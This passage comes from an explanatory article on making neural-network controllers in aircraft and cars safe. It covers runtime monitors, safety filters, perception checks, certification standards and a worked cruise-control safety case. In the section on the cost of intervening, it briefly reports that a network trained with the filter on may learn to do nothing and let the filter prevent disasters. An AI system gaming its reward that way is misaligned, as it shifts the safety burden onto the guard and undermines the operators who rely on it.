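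Engineers can reply that a backup only has to keep the plant safe until a person decides what to do or the plant can stop safely. An aircraft can circle while the person decides, as long as it has fuel, and a car can slow down and pull over. The proof then has to cover the whole sequence, including the time the person needs. This is harder than proving that a car can brake, but much narrower than verifying every decision on a journey.

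Backup controllers on different machines can also interfere with one another. If two aircraft approach the same boundary from different directions, each may turn away from it and into the other's path. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026) describes an extension of Simplex in which every machine runs its own monitor, but notes that the safety argument must then also cover interactions between machines.

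### The cost of intervening

A filter that makes the smallest possible change can leave the plant close to danger. Suppose a faulty network in the running example always proposes 0. Once the plant has drifted beyond 0.75, the filter returns it to 0.9 at each step, give or take the disturbance. The plant then stays between 0.8 and 1, and the filter has to act at every step. This is safe under the model, but the control is poor. Simplex moves the plant closer to its target, but then the network takes over again and the plant drifts again.

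Training can even encourage this behaviour. A network that is trained with the filter on and rewarded for saving energy may learn to do nothing and leave the filter to prevent disasters. Penalising the network each time the filter intervenes during training would discourage this.

The flight tests of Guardrails show how a safety filter can hinder a good operator. The filter began to act well before the jet reached its lowest permitted altitude, and the jet bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing towards that limit. If the filter took over more strongly, the jet would bob less, but the pilot would have less control. Another approach is to give the network information from the safe controller so that it can avoid situations that trigger a switch. *Synergistic Simplex* describes a design called Neural Simplex that does this in a limited way to reduce unnecessary interventions.

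Engineers can also learn from how often the guard intervenes. One intervention in a thousand hours suggests that the network has learned the task, while one every minute suggests that the network needs more training or that the limits are too tight. Operators should therefore record every intervention, even if nothing dangerous followed.

### The guard needs a proof too

A monitor replaces the proof of the network with a proof of the monitor, the backup and the switch between controllers. This is usually worthwhile because all three can be small. But some filters use a neural network as their barrier function, and that network then needs a proof. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) points out that shields based on unverified certificates don't guarantee correctness. It proposes verifying the certificate while the machine runs.

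The proof also depends on the plant model, and a filter can be more sensitive to model errors than a well-designed controller. In the running example, u = −0.7x keeps the plant within 1 even if the true growth factor is 1.6 instead of 1.2. The filter leaves no margin for such an error because it makes the smallest change that is safe under the model. At x = 0.9 it changes a proposed input of 0 to −0.18, and with a factor of 1.6 the plant moves to 1.26 before any disturbance.

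Designing the filter for the whole range of factors fixes this. At x = 0.9, the action must then lie between −1.98 and −0.54, so the filter changes a proposed 0 to −0.54. The extra caution will often be unnecessary, but engineers can reduce it by measuring the plant more accurately.

Some proofs are useful even with a guard in place. If engineers can prove that the network stays within the envelope across most of its operating range, they know that the guard will rarely have to act. The guard is then less likely to fail just when the network does something dangerous.

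### Guarding a perception module

A guard needs the state and a plant model to check a proposed action. Checking a perception module's reading in the same way would require the true state, which the module is there to estimate, so the guard has to rely on indirect signs that something is wrong.

One sign is a reading that the plant model rules out. If the plant in the running example was at 0.5 and the controller applied −0.35, the next state must be between 0.15 and 0.35. A reading of 0.8 is therefore wrong. But if every reading is 0.3 too high, the difference between the expected and the actual reading shifts by only 0.06 at each step, which can easily be mistaken for a disturbance. This check finds sudden faults much better than constant ones.

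A monitor for unfamiliar inputs flags images unlike those in the training data. It might compare the values inside the network with those recorded during training, as in the motorway study of Audi's network, or check whether several separately trained networks disagree. Manganaris and colleagues list poor performance in unfamiliar settings among the known weaknesses of learned robot controllers, so such a warning is useful. It doesn't prove an error, however, because the network may handle an unfamiliar image correctly. The network may also misread an ordinary image without triggering a warning.

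False alarms are a practical problem too. If a camera delivers ten images a second and the monitor wrongly rejects 1% of them, it raises a false alarm every ten seconds on average. To average one false alarm per 1,000 hours, it could wrongly reject only one image in 36 million. Requiring several alarms in a row before acting reduces false alarms, but the machine then takes longer to react to a real fault.

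Engineers can also add a second perception system. If each system misses 1% of obstacles and their errors are independent, both miss the same obstacle once in 10,000 cases. If both fail on the same foggy images, the rate could stay close to one in 100. *Synergistic Simplex* warns that copies of learned components are vulnerable to shared faults, and recommends different algorithms or sensors. The second system can also have a simpler task than the first, such as a radar that detects whether anything solid is within braking distance, without having to tell a cyclist from a signpost.

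After a perception fault is detected, the machine still has no reliable estimate of its state. In the running example, the controller can use the plant model to predict the state for a while. If the last reading was exact, the plant is certain to stay within 1 of its target for six more steps, but by the seventh it could be 1.29 away. A faulty controller is easier to replace because its backup can run as long as the readings remain good. After a perception failure, the backup has to reach a safe stop before the prediction becomes useless.

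## What do safety standards ask of a learned controller?

A company that wants to put a learned controller into an aircraft or a car usually has to convince a regulator or an independent assessor that the machine is safe. Proofs, tests and guards help only if the assessor accepts them as evidence. Safety standards describe the evidence assessors expect, but engineers wrote the most important standards for software that people program line by line.

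### How conventional standards build assurance

In the conventional process, as the National Academies describe it, engineers identify the hazards, estimate how likely and how harmful each one is, and choose safeguards. They turn the safeguards into requirements, build the system to meet them, and verify that it does. They then monitor and maintain the system in service, and document every change.

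Suppose an oven must stay below 400°F to prevent a fire. Engineers could require the heater to switch off within two seconds of the oven reaching 390°F. They divide this requirement among the components. The thermometer has to be accurate to within 3°F, the software has to check the reading every second, and the switch has to open within half a second. A programmer writes the software's part as a line of code, and a tester feeds in a reading of 391°F to see whether it works. An assessor can trace the requirement from the fire hazard to the line of code and back.

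IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety systems, and many industry-specific standards build on it. It has four safety integrity levels. At level 3, a safety function that runs continuously must have a dangerous failure less than once in ten million hours on average. Testing can't show such a low rate for software, so the standard prescribes development methods that become stricter with the level. Hess, Piscol and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control* that the standard explicitly recommends formal methods, particularly at the higher levels.

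Aviation's software standard, DO-178C, has five levels, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where a failure has no effect on safety. At levels A to C, developers have to trace the code to detailed requirements and show that their tests execute every statement. In ordinary software, a statement that no test executes may mean that a requirement is missing or that the code has an unintended function. A supplement, DO-333, lets developers replace some tests with formal proofs.

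Collins Aerospace, an avionics manufacturer, explained in 2023 slides why this doesn't work for neural networks. Full coverage is too easy to reach, and it can't reveal unintended behaviour. In the running example's two-unit network, a single test at x = 1 switches one unit on and the other off, so it can execute every line of the program. The test gives the same coverage if the weights of 0.7 are changed to 2.3, even though that change makes the loop unstable. Tracing fails too, because no single weight represents a design choice that meets a particular requirement.

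### Aviation: assurance for the learning process

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposes to close this gap with "learning assurance". Developers have to show that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the network meets its requirements at a stated level of performance and handles new data and disturbances. Much of the evidence therefore concerns the data, the training and the tests of the trained network rather than individual lines of code. In 2023, EASA and Collins Aerospace published a joint study of how formal methods could contribute to learning assurance.

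Under Issue 02 of its concept paper, from 2024, EASA will initially accept supervised learning only at level C or below, and unsupervised learning only at level D. This excludes any network whose failure could by itself crash an aircraft. Conventional practice sometimes allows a lower level for a component if an independent one can catch its failures, but EASA does not allow this inside the part of the system that contains the network. The guidance also requires the weights to stay fixed after approval.

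These limits are guidance, and EASA is still developing binding rules. In November 2025, it published a proposal for detailed specifications that respond to the EU's AI Act. The rules build on Issue 02, according to EASA's terms of reference for the work, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had still not issued its responses in September, as Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will apply the general rules to individual areas of aviation.

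Issue 02 covers systems that assist people or work under their full oversight. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03 that adds reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", in which a person may supervise remotely or not at all. The consultation ran until 12 August.

Industry is writing its own standard under two names, ARP6983 at SAE International and ED-324 at its European counterpart EUROCAE. It grew out of SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, a gap analysis that examined why existing standards can't be used reliably for AI. SAE International and EUROCAE's slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), describe a draft limited to supervised learning before deployment, up to level C. For ground-based air traffic software, the draft allows networks one level higher than EASA does.

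A first ballot at SAE drew about 1,800 comments, and the target publication date has since moved from June to 31 December 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* working group page still lists ED-324 as a draft. It also lists an analysis of what the standard would need for reinforcement learning, due in June 2027.

ASTM International's standard F3269, published in 2017 and revised in 2021, describes how to limit the behaviour of a complex aircraft function with runtime assurance, in which a monitor can hand control to a trusted backup. It does not address the network's training. Developers need demanding evidence for the monitor and backup instead of the network, an approach that suits controllers better than perception modules. To support a function above level C in Europe, the monitor and backup would presumably have to sit outside the part that contains the network, and the regulator would have to accept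 them as independent.

### Road vehicles and general guidance

ISO 26262, the main standard for electronics in cars, covers faults such as a broken sensor or a programming error. A neural network that fails to detect an unusual trailer in a camera image may have neither fault. ISO 21448 therefore covers hazards from systems that work as designed but aren't good enough for the situation.

ISO/PAS 8800 adds guidance on AI to both. Hess and colleagues report that it requires logic that keeps a learned component within preset limits, possibly with a non-AI backup. They also report that it calls for mathematically supported techniques, because the usual process still leaves an enormous amount of testing.

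UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, centres on a safety case, a structured argument in which evidence and reasoning support every claim. The standard covers perception and control under separate headings but lets developers choose their methods. Its third edition, from 2023, added material on self-driving trucks.

ISO/IEC TR 5469 is a technical report, so it gives guidance but sets no requirements. It sorts AI components by how they are used and by how far existing safety standards can cover the technology. A small controller with a closed-loop proof could plausibly end up in an easier class than a large camera network. A successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to turn the guidance into requirements and was still in draft in 2025. An overview on the website of ONR, the UK's nuclear regulator, includes TR 5469 and ISO/PAS 8800, both from 2024.

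| Document | Version | Control and perception | Formal proofs | Learning in operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper | Issue 02 (2024); Issue 03 proposed in 2026 | Same process | Possible as supporting evidence | Excluded in Issue 02 |
| ARP6983 / ED-324 | Draft | Same process | 2025 slides emphasise measured performance instead | Excluded |
| ASTM F3269 | 2021 revision | Limits a function's behaviour, so fits control better | Useful for the monitor and backup | Possible in principle behind the guard |
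| ISO/PAS 8800 | 2024 | Same framework | Encouraged | Updates need a new evaluation |
| UL 4600 | Third edition (2023) | Separate topics in one safety case | Possible as evidence for a claim | Safety case would have to cover it |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | 2024 | Classes depend on use and technology | Recommended for limits on behaviour | Sets no rule |

In aviation, how a network was trained currently matters more than what it does. The draft of ED-324 covers a network that copies an MPC, because it learns from labelled examples, but would not cover the InnoCube satellite's network, which was trained by reinforcement learning. Yet a closed-loop proof applies to the finished weights in either case. A developer could also use supervised learning to train a second network to imitate one trained by reinforcement learning. The labels would then come from the first network, and an assessor would have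 good reason to ask who had checked them.

A controller with fixed weights can still receive verified updates. The National Academies argue that systems in open environments need such updates, as part of an "outer loop" in which engineers collect unfamiliar cases, retrain the network and adapt the rest of the system.

### Functional safety and data-driven control

Hess and colleagues ask how far a safety filter can satisfy standards of this kind. They break risk down into four factors:

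risk = R · P(critical event) · P(loss of control) · P(severe harm)

R is how often the controller behaves hazardously. Each probability is conditional on the previous stage having occurred. Suppose a learned cruise controller fails to brake properly once in 1,000 hours. One failure in ten leads to a critical situation, one critical situation in a hundred can't be brought under control, and one resulting crash in ten causes severe harm. The risk is one severe crash in ten million hours.

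A safety filter acts on the third factor. In theory it reduces the probability of losing control to zero, provided the disturbances are known, the state is measured accurately and the safe set has been certified. The filter can also handle some changes since training, because it works the same way for any network.

Hess and colleagues assume a perfectly measured state in their analysis, and acknowledge that in practice a filter can only lower the probability of a crash. If a fifth of the severe crashes in the example come from wrong distance readings that the filter also relies on, even a perfect filter leaves a risk of one severe crash in 50 million hours. Someone still has to identify the hazards and define the conditions in which the car may operate. Certifying the safe set can take as much work as validating the controller, so filters have not been shown to reduce the overall effort.

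### A safety case for a camera-based cruise controller

A hypothetical cruise control shows how different kinds of evidence can be combined. It uses a small neural controller to follow the car ahead on dry motorways in daylight. A neural network estimates the gap from camera images, and successive estimates give the other car's speed. The main claim is that the risk of the cruise control causing a severe crash stays below an agreed limit.

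The engineers start by working out how accurate the camera has to be. At 30 metres per second, the controller keeps a measured gap of at least 52 metres, as in the competition's cruise-control rule. They assume that the car ahead can brake at up to 8 m/s², while their own car manages at least 6 m/s² after half a second's delay. If both cars travel at 30 metres per second, the true gap has to be at least:

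30 × 0.5 + 30²/(2 × 6) − 30²/(2 × 8) ≈ 34 metres

This leaves 18 metres for errors in the measured gap if the measured speed of the car ahead is correct. If that car is really travelling at 25 metres per second, it can stop in a shorter distance, and the required gap rises to 51 metres. The engineers therefore limit both errors together. The measured gap may be at most 5 metres too large, and the measured speed at most 3 metres per second too high. With both errors at their limits, the required gap is about 44 metres, and adding the distance error gives 49, which is within the 52 metres.

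| Claim | Main evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The list of hazards is complete, including needless braking | Hazard analysis, accident data, independent review | A hazard nobody thought of |
| The car notices when it leaves its permitted conditions and responds safely | Tests in fog, rain and darkness, and of the handover or slowdown | Conditions that change gradually |
| If the camera's errors stay within both limits, the car never hits the one ahead | Closed-loop proof for all permitted speeds | Wrong assumptions about braking or delay |
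| The brakes deliver at least 6 m/s² within half a second | Track measurements, including with worn parts | Poor maintenance |
| The camera's errors rarely exceed the limits | Separate test data for each scenario | Road scenes missing from the tests |
| A radar-based emergency brake acts when the camera is wrong | Conventional software verification, fault injection, road tests | Faults that affect both systems |
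| Cars that cut in too closely don't raise the risk above the limit | Traffic data, simulation, track tests | Different driving habits in another country |
| The installed software computes the same function as the verified network | Comparison of outputs, bounds on rounding errors | A change in the compiler or chip |
| The other claims remain true after release | Monitoring in service, new verification for each update | Unreported failures |

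Only the third claim rests mainly on a closed-loop proof. The proof applies to the car only while the camera's errors stay within the limits. It doesn't cover another car cutting in 20 metres ahead, because the gap is then too small from the start.

For the camera claim, the engineers could count lapses in which the error exceeds a limit for long enough to matter. If they drive 3,000 hours without one, they can state with 95% confidence that lapses occur less than once in 1,000 hours in similar conditions. If the radar system also fails in at most one lapse in 1,000, both fail together less than once in a million hours, and only some of those cases lead to a crash. But multiplying these figures assumes that the failures are independent. The camera network could fail on a stationary lorry with an unusual shape, while the radar software ignores the lorry because it usually filters out stationary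 objects such as signs. The engineers should therefore test for shared failures directly.

### Can existing standards be stretched?

SAE International and EUROCAE want to keep the existing standards for the whole aircraft and add a new one for the part that learns. They regard a deployed network as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. Suppliers and assessors can therefore keep most of their familiar process. The approach is most convincing for functions whose failure would do little harm, such as those at level D of DO-178C, where the standard doesn't require the code coverage and detailed tracing that are hard to apply to neural networks.

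Critics doubt that objectives for the component can support the safety argument at higher levels. *Formulating an Engineering Framework for Future AI Certification in Aviation* reports the criticism that some of EASA's objectives can be verified only by experiment, and others not at all. Better training data and good test results may not be enough either. The second car network of Prebet and colleagues had both and still failed its formal check.

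Clavière and colleagues would therefore prove the requirement for the whole system directly. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, also consider the assurance of autonomous systems an unresolved problem. Much current practice follows methods for conventional machines, but they think real autonomy requires a "step change" in verification. The National Academies take a middle position and would keep the usual sequence of requirements, implementation and verification but change what engineers do in each phase.

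Engineers may have to redo a whole system-level argument when they install a new brake or camera, unless the components have clear limits, like the two error limits in the cruise-control example. The argument also depends on models, which may not capture the limits of real hardware. Farrell and colleagues describe a robot for capturing space debris, for which engineers combined proofs with monitors that checked the requirements during operation. Some requirements seemed satisfied in simulation, but the limitations of the physical hardware caused problems.

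The system-level argument is stronger when the controller has a good plant model, but component-level evidence is still needed to show that the installed software matches the verified network. Component-level evidence matters much more for a camera network, because any argument about the whole car depends on the network's measured error rate.
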